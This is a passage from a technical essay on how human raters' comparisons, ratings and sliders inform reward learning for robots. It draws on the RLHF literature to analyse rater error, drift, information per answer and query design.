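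Comparing segments can recover some of these distances because a segment's total reward is the sum of the rewards within it. If an error-free oracle prefers one clean movement to two rough ones, but three rough ones to one clean one, the clean movement is worth between two and three rough ones. Olsthoorn's arm crosses the via-point only once per attempt, so its attempts offer no such combinations. Comparing them would show that a 1 cm miss is better than a 2 cm miss, but not how much better.

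Errors provide the missing information if they become rarer as the gap grows. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who picks A over B with probability $p$ reveals a gap of

$$\text{total of } A - \text{total of } B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the oracle picks A 73% of the time, for instance, the implied gap between the two totals is 1. If it always picks A, no finite gap is large enough, and the fit keeps pushing the totals apart until something else stops it. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, one limit was a penalty on large weights in the neural network. They adjusted the penalty so that the error on held-out comparisons stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the error on the training comparisons. With a perfect oracle, the size of the learned gaps therefore depends partly on settings like this penalty.

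An oracle with suitable random errors can convey more about the shape of the reward function than a perfect one. But the algorithms in the B-Pref tests learned less well when the oracle sometimes answered at random. On those tasks, ranking behaviors correctly seems to have mattered more than showing how far apart their rewards were.

Occasional careless answers also make large gaps hard to measure. If a rater answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assume, the rater gives the right answer 90.7% of the time when the gap is 3 and 94.8% when it is 6. Each pair would need about 330 answers before this difference exceeded two standard errors. In practice, comparisons can measure the distance between similar segments much better than between very different ones.

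People's errors may also reflect how hard a difference is to see rather than how much it matters. A rater may often fail to see whether the arm missed by 1 cm or 2 cm, even if that centimetre decides whether a part fits. The model would then infer only a small difference in reward, because it can't distinguish a difference that is hard to see from one that doesn't matter. A rater who does notice the difference can use ratings to show that it is important.

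The overall scale of the learned reward is also arbitrary, but it can still affect learning. Christiano and colleagues gave their algorithms a small bonus for random behaviour to keep them exploring. If the learned rewards doubled, this bonus would count for half as much, so the researchers rescaled the rewards to a fixed standard deviation of 1 for the simulated robots and 0.05 for Atari.

Exact reward totals aren't necessarily more useful to the learner than comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also tried an oracle that reported the true total reward of each segment, and fitted the reward model to these totals. On the simulated robots, with 700 labels and five runs per condition, comparisons worked much better, even though they contained less information. The researchers think the exact totals were hard to fit because the rewards varied so much in size. On Atari, where they had reduced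 each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

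## How consistent are human raters?

The contractors who compared clips of Atari games for Ibarz and colleagues gave wrong answers 5% to 10% of the time. How much such errors harm a robot's learning depends on their cause. Suppose Olsthoorn's arm performs the same rollout three times and receives grades of 7, 5 and 6. The rater may have misjudged the distance by chance, or become stricter during the session. A different person may have given the 5. Or the arm may have improved in the meantime, making a rollout that once looked good look mediocre.

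An experimenter can tell these causes apart by recording some rollouts and showing them more than once. Showing a rater the same rollouts twice within a few minutes, mixed in with others, measures random error. If the rater grades them lower at the end of a session than at the start, the rater's scale has drifted. Showing them to several people measures disagreement. To test whether judgement depends on the robot's current performance, the experimenter can show them to one group that has just watched a clumsy robot and another that has just watched a skilled one.

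Agreement figures also depend on the number of possible answers. Two people who guess will agree half the time with two grades, but only one time in eight with eight grades. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If raters use all grades equally often, 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.50 with two grades and 0.71 with eight.

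### Random error

Daniel and colleagues assumed that people rate a robot's actions with considerable noise, citing earlier studies by Thomaz and Breazeal and by Cakmak and Thomaz. Their program's estimate of this noise also includes the effect of anything that influences the ratings but is missing from the reward model's features. In the grasping experiment, the model received only the fingertip forces, while the rater also cared whether the box kept its orientation. Two grasps with similar forces could therefore deserve different grades, and the program would treat the difference as noise even if the rater was consistent.

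If two raters each answer a comparison wrongly with probability $e$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. At the error rates on Atari, they would agree on between 82% and 90.5% of comparisons.

Ibarz and colleagues describe these errors as random, but a contractor who always values hitting the ball above scoring would also give answers that conflict with the game score. Only asking the same question again can distinguish random errors from a consistent preference. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* leaves measuring raters' consistency to future work.

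People who give feedback while the robot is moving also give it late. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) puts the typical delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The robot in that study made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so the feedback arrived 6 to 24 decisions late. The program can subtract a fixed delay, but it still credits some feedback to the wrong movement because the delay varies.

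### A scale that drifts

Drift in a rater's standards can distort the learned reward even if the rater never makes a random error. Suppose a rater gives a 5 to a 3 cm miss early in training, becomes stricter as the arm improves, and later gives a 5 to a 1 cm miss. A reward model trained on all the grades together will score the two misses equally, so training on that reward will do little to improve the policy further.

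Rater drift is hard to isolate during training because the rater gets tired while the robot improves. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which trainers gave less feedback as learning went on. Fatigue could explain this, but the trainers may also have stopped praising what the robot already did well. Replaying some poor early rollouts late in the session would help distinguish these explanations, because a tired rater would respond weakly to them too, while a rater who judges by the robot's current performance would mark them down.

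*Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* places the boundaries between grades so that the reward model assigns as many segments to each grade as the rater did. This adjusts for a rater who is strict or lenient throughout, but not for one who becomes stricter, because the same boundaries apply to early and late ratings.

### Disagreement between people

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, asked five people which of two videos showed simulated robot hands moving in a more human-like way. The raters' preferences mostly agreed, but some conflicted. Each person saw a different random sample of videos, so differences between the samples may explain some of the conflict. The researchers told raters to choose only when they saw a clear difference, and in the evaluations the raters answered "not sure" 51% to 62% of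 the time.

Research on language models provides clearer figures. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), paid raters compared text summaries and agreed with the researchers 73% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest. It is probably easier to judge which robot moved further than which summary is better, but judging which robot moved more naturally may be no easier.

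*Similarity as Reward Alignment* cites research on language models in which human raters disagreed about 25% of the time. It also cites a finding that learning can suffer when 10% of answers are wrong. These percentages measure different things, namely disagreement between raters and errors in their answers. If the disagreement came entirely from independent random errors, each rater would be wrong only about 15% of the time. Differences in taste could produce the same disagreement without any rater being wrong.

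Combining several people's answers helps estimate how much of the disagreement is random. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. It would have risen to 81% if the researchers were always right, all pairs were equally hard and the raters' errors were independent, or to 78% if the researchers instead made as many errors as the raters. Independent errors could therefore explain most of the disagreement in that study.

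*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the largest recent collections of human judgements in robotics. Crowdworkers made 8,749 comparisons between videos of robot policies attempting the same simulated task. These comparisons ranked six policies in the same order as progress scores from a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text. Two random rankings of six policies would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching.

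However, a ranking can be reliable even when individual answers aren't. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each pair of policies received about 580. Even if people chose the better policy's video only 60% of the time, the majority would almost certainly favour the better policy.

Individual raters matter more when each one trains a robot alone. In the user study from *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, seven people taught a simulated running robot, Cheetah. One person's ratings led to a final reward below −10, while the other runs ended above zero and usually above 20. White and colleagues suspect that some participants misunderstood the task, and they separately report results for the best three alone. A robot's owner could not select raters this way, because identifying the best ones requires the true reward.

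### Feedback that depends on the robot's current performance

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge a movement differently depending on how the learner usually behaves. Participants recruited online trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing green cells. The researchers told them the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them examples. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats).

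The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds, it walked through the green cells, detoured around them or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the detour, so all participants judged the same first step.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
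| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

On average, people who had seen a bad dog praised the step, while the others punished it. The "bad" group's ratings differed significantly from those of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Ratings also varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of more than a fifth of the scale.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the advantage of an action,

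$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $Q$ is the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V$ is the total expected from the learner's usual behaviour. Suppose three possible steps lead to totals of 2, 5 and 10. If the dog usually takes the worst step, the middle one has an advantage of 5 − 2 = 3 and earns praise. If the dog usually takes the best step, the middle one has an advantage of 5 − 10 = −5.

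The formula doesn't fit all the results. A dog that always takes the detour neither gains nor loses by taking it again, so the advantage is zero, but the "alright" group gave clearly negative feedback. They may have been annoyed that the dog repeated the detour after two rounds of training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that feedback depends on past behaviour than that it equals the advantage. It also compared different people, so it doesn't show how one person's feedback changes as a robot learns.

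Policy-dependent feedback causes problems for a program that treats it as a fixed reward. As the robot adopts a good movement, its advantage shrinks to zero and the praise fades. MacGlashan and colleagues report that TAMER, an earlier method that learns a fixed reward function from feedback, could then unlearn the behaviour. Their method, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, so it can use feedback that would seem inconsistent if treated as a fixed reward. They used COACH to teach five behaviours to a real TurtleBot robot.

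Comparisons can avoid part of this problem, because a change in the rater's expectations may affect both clips equally. But beliefs about the robot can change which clip a person prefers. A fast route along a ledge looks better if the robot seems skilled than if it seems likely to fall. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a study of such beliefs in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reports that showing people a single video beforehand significantly shifted their preferences.

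### Which error model fits people?

The common error models differ in how often they predict a wrong answer when one segment is clearly better. The table gives the chance of a wrong comparison for several differences in true total reward. The values for Gaussian noise assume that the rater gives each segment a noisy grade and picks the segment with the higher grade.

| Error model | Difference 0.5 | Difference 1 | Difference 3 | Difference 5 |
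|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1 | 36% | 24% | 1.7% | 0.02% |
| Fixed 5% of wrong answers | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Bradley-Terry | 38% | 27% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Bradley-Terry with 10% random answers | 39% | 29% | 9.3% | 5.6% |

Christiano and colleagues used the model in the last row. Tests with oracles commonly use a fixed share of wrong answers. B-Pref and *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) both set it at 10%.

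Human errors seem to become rarer as the difference between the two options grows. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with each other at rates that correspond to an error rate of about 23% on the hardest pairs and 11% on the easiest, if their errors were independent. A fixed error rate would give the same agreement on both.

The robot-hand experiments provide weaker evidence for the same pattern. On a task with a pen, the raters of Ding and colleagues preferred the policy trained on human feedback in 74% of trials, never preferred the original one, and were unsure in 26%. On a catching task, they were unsure in 71% of trials, and their preferences were split 18% to 11%. The pattern arises partly because raters who state a preference more often must answer "not sure" less often. Each task also had only about 30 trials.

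People probably make some careless errors even on obvious pairs, and Christiano and colleagues in effect allowed for a 5% error rate on them. The error rates observed on Atari were averages over all comparisons, including hard ones. If people err more on hard pairs, their error rate on obvious pairs must have been below the average. The 5% allowance may therefore be slightly too high where the average was near 5%.

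*Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* uses a model in which raters are most likely to give the wrong grade near the boundary between two grades. In an example with five equally wide grades, a segment in the middle of the third grade gets that grade 62% of the time and each neighbouring grade 19% of the time. A segment on the boundary between two grades gets each of them 46% of the time. This model is more plausible for coarse grades than constant Gaussian noise. Constant Gaussian noise is also wrong at the ends of a scale, because a rater who can give at most 1,000 points can underrate a perfect grasp but not overrate it.

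These models describe errors that average out or that a learner can correct by asking often enough. Systematic error behaves differently. If a rater's grades are off by $b$ on average and scatter with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error of the mean of $n$ independent grades is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

In the dog experiment, the "bad" and "alright" groups differed by 28 points, and individual people's feedback scattered by about 22 points. Averaging the feedback of 25 people reduces the scatter to about 4.4 points but leaves the 28-point difference unchanged. To correct for that difference, the learner would have to consider how the dog had been behaving. Recent tests still tend to imitate human error with B-Pref's formulas. Kim and colleagues, for example, left tests with real people to future work.

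### What makes raters more consistent?

Comparing two segments doesn't require a scale, so a rater who becomes stricter can still pick the same one. Daniel and colleagues accepted that people are better at relative judgements, but chose ratings because a single comparison conveys so little information.

But comparisons take longer than ratings. Participants in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* gave about 14 ratings per minute but only 8.7 comparisons. On Cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the clips were so similar. A researcher could use the time saved by using ratings to collect repeated ratings and average out random error, though this would not remove drift.

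The preferences raters express can also depend on how they are asked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work by Bansal and colleagues in which preferences inferred from ratings disagreed significantly with those inferred from rankings. This doesn't show whether ratings or rankings are more consistent, or which are closer to what people want.

The evidence for coarse grades comes from a small test. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, one of the researchers rated Cheetah using between two and eight grades, with three runs for each number. Three to seven grades worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues argue that people struggle to use many grades consistently, but the test measured the robot's performance, not the rater's consistency. With an oracle, which rates consistently, more grades improved learning on Walker but worsened it on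 Quadruped, so too many grades can hurt learning even when the rater is consistent.

Showing raters earlier grades, as Olsthoorn's rating window did, should limit drift, but it can also preserve mistakes. If the first good rollout gets two points too many and the rater grades the next ones to match, the grades become more consistent but share the same error. Olsthoorn did not compare ratings with and without this display, so its effect is unknown.

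Jangir and colleagues asked raters to describe what each robot did before choosing between them, and found that requiring written reasons made the answers more accurate. They give no figures for the improvement, but it is plausible, since someone who has to describe both videos must watch them.

Their raters also had to pass a quiz by judging at least 8 of 10 easy pairs correctly. Someone who guesses between the two videos has a 5% chance of passing. Someone who is right 75% of the time on such pairs has a 53% chance, so the quiz screens out guessers better than careless raters. It also doesn't test how people judge close pairs.

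Raters may agree more often if they discuss the pairs. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons with each other. Discussion can reveal a detail that one person missed or settle what counts as good, but people may also give in to a colleague. Leaving out the paid raters with the poorest agreement did not help.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also proposes giving raters several written rules and asking for a separate judgement on each. In Olsthoorn's task with two goals, the rater could judge the via-point and the line separately and would not have to apply the same trade-off in every grade. But the engineer would again have to choose the weights.

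*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* recommends telling raters about the robot's known limitations and periodically showing them videos of its current behaviour during training, to reduce the effect of mistaken beliefs about the robot. These videos can change people's preferences, so they must be representative of what the robot does. Showing only its best attempts could make raters agree with one another while giving them all the same false impression.

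## How much information does one human answer carry?

A comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a careful rating can carry two or three. In practice the advantage of ratings is often smaller, because a person's scale can shift between answers and the learning program may use exact numbers poorly. How long each answer takes also matters.

A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If the arm's via-point is in one of 16 equally likely places, the learner needs four bits to find it, so it needs at least four error-free yes/no answers.

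### Bits in a comparison and in a rating

An error-free comparison carries one bit if the learner considers both answers equally likely beforehand. If the answer is wrong with probability $e$, it carries

$$1 - H(e), \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

The entropy $H$ measures the uncertainty that remains after the answer. A comparison carries 0.71 bits when 5% of answers are wrong and 0.53 bits when 10% are. People's error rates on Atari were between these two values. These figures apply when errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, and when the learner knows the error rate but can't predict the answer. If the reward model already predicts the answer with 90% confidence, and is right that often, even an error-free answer adds only 0.47 bits on average.

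For a rating, the calculation needs to know how much the attempts differ. Suppose their true rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, and the rater adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20, as the oracle of Daniel and colleagues did. A rating then carries

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{100^2}{20^2}\right) = 2.35 \text{ bits}.$$

This is an upper limit for real ratings, because the formula assumes a continuous, unbounded scale. It also assumes that the learner knows both standard deviations and nothing else about the attempt. Each rating carries less information as the policy improves and its attempts become more alike. If the rewards vary by only 20, the figure drops to 0.5 bits.

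If the same rater grades two of the original attempts but reports only which grade is higher, that answer carries about 0.8 of the 4.7 bits that the two grades would carry together.

That calculation assumes that the rater's scale stays fixed. If the scale also shifts unpredictably between queries, with a standard deviation of 60, the total rating error rises to 63 and a rating carries only 0.9 bits. The comparison still carries 0.8 bits, because the shift affects both attempts equally. Whether ratings are more informative than comparisons therefore depends largely on how stable people's scales are.

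### The argument for ratings

Daniel and colleagues chose ratings because a comparison provides only one bit. They cite a review by the psychologist Miller, who concluded from several experiments that people can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits about a stimulus that varies in one dimension, which is enough to tell apart 3 to 15 levels. For attempts whose rewards vary by 100, this would mean a rating noise of 7 to 35, so the noise of 20 that Daniel and colleagues gave their oracle is plausible by this standard.

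Miller's range is only a rough guide to robot ratings, because a person grading a grasp has to weigh several qualities and decide what counts as good, as well as perceive differences. Daniel and colleagues note that people can convey more when a stimulus has more dimensions, but a single grade reduces those dimensions to one number.

Ratings can also express things that a comparison can't. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of someone comparing two poor attempts, who can pick the better one but can't tell the learner that both are bad. The learner may then end up with mediocre behaviour because it has no measure of how far it is from the goal.

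With simulated raters and equal numbers of queries, ratings taught the Walker robot better than comparisons did when the rating scale had five or six grades. On Quadruped, ratings were better with two or three grades. The simulated raters used evenly spaced boundaries between grades, which may have been a poor choice for Quadruped.

### Why exact scores taught less than comparisons

Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to compare clips consistently than to give consistent scores, especially on the simulated robots. They don't report measuring this difference.

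Comparisons also taught the simulated robots much better than an oracle's exact totals did, which human inconsistency can't explain. In principle, the totals should have worked much better, since anyone who knows them also knows which segment is better.

The likely reason is how the program fits the two kinds of answer. When it fits scores, it minimises the squared difference between the predicted and true totals. Suppose three segments have true totals of 100, 2 and 1, and the reward model predicts 90, 1 and 2. The squared errors are 100, 1 and 1, so training mostly corrects the prediction for the first segment, even though the model already ranks it correctly. The model ranks the other two in the wrong order, but they contribute only 2 of the total error of 102.

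With comparisons, the same predictions produce almost no penalty for the pairs that include the first segment, because the model already assigns high probability to the right answer. The reversed pair has a penalty of 1.31, so training mostly corrects that pair. This could help a robot that is still learning to tell bad attempts from slightly better ones.

Clipping the rewards in the Atari games removed this imbalance, which may be why neither kind of answer was consistently better there. Christiano and colleagues couldn't clip the rewards for the robots, because the relative sizes of those rewards matter for learning.

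A later experiment is consistent with this explanation. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) also fitted ratings by squared error, but their simulated raters used a scale from 1 to 10, so no segment's rating could be hundreds of times larger than another's and dominate the fit. Other types of feedback, including ratings, could match or beat comparisons in many of their ten simulated environments. The experiment isn't a direct test, though, because the learning algorithms and many other details differed from those of Christiano and colleagues.

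### Answers per minute

Ratings are faster to give than comparisons, partly because people only have to watch one clip. In the user study from *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, 20 people spent 30 minutes on each kind of feedback. They could choose between only two grades, so a rating, like a comparison, carried at most one bit, and any advantage had to come from speed or the learning method. On Cheetah and Swimmer, the robots learned about as well from ratings as from comparisons, or better. Participants found comparisons more demanding, although they liked the two methods equally.

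At the speeds in this study (14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute), two-grade ratings would convey more information per minute than error-free comparisons if fewer than about 7% of the ratings were wrong. But this assumes that the rater calls half of the clips good. If the rater calls 90% of them bad, the learner can usually guess the grade, and an error-free rating carries only 0.47 bits. Ratings would then convey 6.6 bits per minute, while comparisons could convey up to 8.7. White and colleagues point out that ratings can become very unbalanced during training, which can harm the reward model.

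Christiano and colleagues' contractors were faster, taking three to five seconds per comparison. If 5% to 10% of their answers were wrong, they would have provided at most 6 to 14 bits per minute. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computer time. Reducing the number of labels further would therefore have saved little money on these simulated tasks.

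Clip length affects how quickly people answer and how useful each answer is. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. A longer clip shows more of the robot's behaviour but still yields only one answer. Comparing single frames on the simulated robots would have required many more answers to get the same result, even with an oracle.

Very short clips also waste a person's time, because it takes a while just to understand what is happening. A half-second clip might take three seconds to judge, the same as a 1.5-second clip. Beyond a certain length, the time to judge a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true, which were between one and two seconds long. On Atari, longer clips were often easier to judge because they showed more context.

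*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off between richer answers and faster ones on a simpler task, teaching a program which words are positive. The researchers timed answers from people recruited online, then used simulated annotators based on human data to test how quickly the program learned. The table combines their figures. The bit values are upper limits, and the total time is the number of answers multiplied by the time per answer.

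| Answer | Bits | Seconds | Bits per minute | Answers to reach 75% accuracy | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 14 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 3 | 6.5 | 28 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank four words and mark the last positive one | 6.9 | 17.3 | 24 | 191 | 55 |

(Ranking four words and marking a cut-off has 120 possible outcomes, which gives 6.9 bits. The paper's own table puts the figure at about 4.3, which does not match its formula.)

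Ranking needed the fewest answers, but picking one word was slightly faster overall. Richer answers would probably save less time with robots, because a person can read four words at a glance but has to watch four clips.

### Choosing a question the person can answer

A learner can also get more from each answer by asking better questions. Asking the questions whose answers the robot is least able to predict can produce ones that a person can't answer either. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to move. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be the right one, asking a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second splits the range in half, but hardly anyone could see the difference.

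Their rule chooses the query $Q$ with the largest expected information gain:

$$\text{gain}(Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\right].$$

Here $q$ is the person's answer and $\omega$ is the set of weights that describes what the person wants, such as how much speed matters compared with safety. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, averaged over all the weights it considers possible. This uncertainty comes from the person's difficulty in choosing.

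Suppose the robot thinks its owner is equally likely to prefer speed or caution. It could ask three questions:

- For two almost identical paths, either type of owner would choose at random. Both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero.
- If one path is fast and the other careful, each type of owner would pick the expected path 95% of the time. The robot can't predict the answer, so the first term is still 1, but the second is only 0.29. The gain is 0.71 bits.
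- If one path smashes a plate and the other is harmless, every owner picks the harmless one. Both terms are zero, and so is the gain.

Bıyık and colleagues compared their rule with volume removal, a popular method that considers only how unpredictable the answer is. They proved that showing the same trajectory twice is an optimal query under volume removal. The method had worked in practice only because the search usually failed to find this useless solution.

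They also added a stopping rule, in which the robot subtracts a penalty for each query from the expected information gain and stops when even the best query has a negative value. With a penalty of 0.2 bits per answer, for example, it would stop once every question was expected to provide less than 0.2 bits. Someone has to set the penalty by deciding how many bits a person's time is worth.

In simulations with 100 sets of weights, the robot learned faster with information gain than with volume removal on all four tasks, and the simulated users made fewer wrong choices. In tests with people, 15 participants answered questions about a simulated car and a robot that tosses objects, and 12 answered questions about a Fetch robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one.

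People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three settings. On the car and tossing tasks, they also failed less often to see a difference between the options, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned with information gain. Bıyık and colleagues did not compare the final behaviour on the Fetch arm. The participants had ranked the task's features beforehand, which probably made their answers more consistent than an ordinary owner's would be.

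Choosing questions by uncertainty doesn't always help. Christiano and colleagues selected the pairs on which predictions from several copies of the reward model differed most. When an oracle answered the questions, this did worse than random selection on some tasks. They describe their selection rule as a crude approximation.

### Sliders

A slider lets a person comparing two clips show how strongly they prefer one. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) compared a slider with three buttons, one for each option and one for "about equal".

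Suppose a path's reward is a weighted sum of its speed and its height, and path P has 2 more units of speed than path Q but 1 less of height. Someone who chooses P reveals only that twice the weight of speed is greater than the weight of height. If the person instead answers with a slider whose far end stands for a reward difference of 1, and moves it halfway towards P, the learner can infer that the difference is exactly 0.5. This answer narrows the possible weights much further, provided the person positions the slider accurately.

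In simulations of a driving task, the slider improved learning with all three methods of choosing queries. With the information gain method, the learned weights had a similarity to the true weights of 0.86 after 20 queries using the slider and 0.77 using the buttons, where 1 is a perfect match.

Wilde and colleagues then asked people to teach a Fetch robot to serve a drink. One experiment had 18 participants and another had 14, and each participant answered ten queries for each method. The slider led to significantly better predictions of ten further answers, but people also gave those answers with a slider, which may have favoured that method. In the first experiment, queries chosen by information gain also led to better predictions than random queries did.

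But the participants did not rate the final behaviour significantly higher after using the slider. They found the buttons slightly easier and saw no significant difference in how well the two let them express themselves.

The benefit may have been smaller partly because people were less precise than the simulated users. On a scale from −1 to 1, Wilde and colleagues assumed a noise of 0.1 in the simulations but used 0.35 for people after trials with a few users. If true preferences are spread evenly over the scale, a slider answer carries up to about 2.4 bits at the lower noise level, compared with 1.2 for the buttons. At the higher level, the slider carries about 0.9 bits and the buttons 0.7, so most of the advantage disappears. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that the higher noise may partly reflect a poor model of how people use the slider.

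### Other forms of feedback

Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of feedback from simulated raters: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections of the learner's own attempts, descriptions (scores for groups of similar situations and actions), and comparisons between such groups. The robots generally learned best from descriptions and group comparisons. Descriptions were also less sensitive to noise than ratings or ordinary comparisons.

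Each reward model had 10,000 examples, whatever the type of feedback. This counts a demonstration, which a person would have to perform, the same as a button press. It is also unclear how people would score thousands of abstract groups of situations, and Metz and colleagues recognise that collecting such feedback is difficult. Their results therefore show what a learner can do with each kind of answer, but not which kind makes the best use of a person's time.

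An experiment with people did hold the time constant. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), expert users spent 21 minutes comparing groups of behaviours in an interactive display and 21 minutes comparing pairs. The average final reward was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, although the users found pairs easier to work with. Groups led to a better policy in seven of ten sessions. That count is only modest evidence that groups are better, because if the two methods were equally good, groups would still win at least seven sessions 17% of the time.

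People may also reveal preferences without answering a question. The 25 participants in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) designed signals for a robot, such as movements or sounds that convey its state. They took 27 seconds on average to answer a query but 9 seconds to pick a behaviour that looked appealing and try it on the robot. A learner can treat these choices as feedback, but they are harder to interpret than answers because people tried some behaviours just to find out what the robot could do.

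Even simple comparisons are too much work for some users. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which aims to personalise assistive robots for people with paralysis, asked participants to compare videos of robot settings. Comparing every pair of the 18 settings would have required 153 answers, but participants managed only about 41 in 30 minutes and became severely fatigued. Those answers carried at most about 41 bits, while ranking all 18 settings takes about 53. When participants could instead describe what they wanted in their own words, they used 73 words on average.

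## Do people judge by the quantity the oracle computes?

People often judge by a different quantity. Most simulated oracles compare partial returns, but in the most direct test of whether people do the same, people also considered where a segment started and where it led. Regret, which accounts for both, predicted their choices better than partial return did. A person who disagrees with an oracle may therefore be using a different criterion rather than making a mistake.

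### Partial return and regret

Suppose a robot in a corridor loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal 5 steps away. It takes two steps towards the goal in segment A and two steps away from it in segment B. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so an oracle that compares partial returns rates them equally, but almost any person would choose A.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best the robot could have done. If every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a segment is

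$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\right],$$

where $V^*$ is the highest total reward the robot can still earn from a state. In the corridor, $V^*$ is minus the number of steps to the goal. Segment A goes from 5 steps away to 3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Segment B goes from 5 steps away to 7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them.

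Both accounts use the Bradley-Terry formula and differ only in the quantity they put into it:

$$P_{\text{partial return}}(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\text{return}_B - \text{return}_A\right)},$$

$$P_{\text{regret}}(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\text{regret}_A - \text{regret}_B\right)}.$$

For the two segments in the corridor, partial return gives a 50% chance of choosing A, and regret gives 98%.

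When chance affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues calculate regret from the quality of each decision:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected total reward if the robot takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Buying a lottery ticket that loses money on average has positive regret even if the ticket wins, although buying the winning ticket has a higher partial return than not playing.

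This difference affects what a learner can find out. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited error-free comparisons by regret are always enough to identify the best policies, because segments with zero regret contain only the best actions. Comparisons by partial return don't guarantee this. In the earlier example of a safe route and a risky shortcut, partial return ranks the shortcut higher when it happens to work out, while regret always ranks the safe route higher.

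### The delivery-van experiment

To find out which account fits people, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The participants judged how a delivery van moved on a 10-by-10 grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It also lost 1 point for each step on ordinary road and 2 for each step on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks.

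The researchers taught participants these rewards as amounts of money and let them drive the van themselves. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. Everyone therefore had the same goal, and the researchers studied how people applied it to short segments.

Knox and colleagues excluded 58 people who did poorly on a quiz about the task and another 35 who preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep. This left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons. The table shows how well each model predicted answers not used to fit it. The loss is the average logarithmic penalty per answer, so lower is better.

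| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Start value, partial return and end value with fitted weights | 0.548 |

The regret model's loss was 0.120 lower than that of guessing, and the partial return model's was 0.073 lower. No model could have achieved a loss close to zero, partly because each answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.693 under every model.

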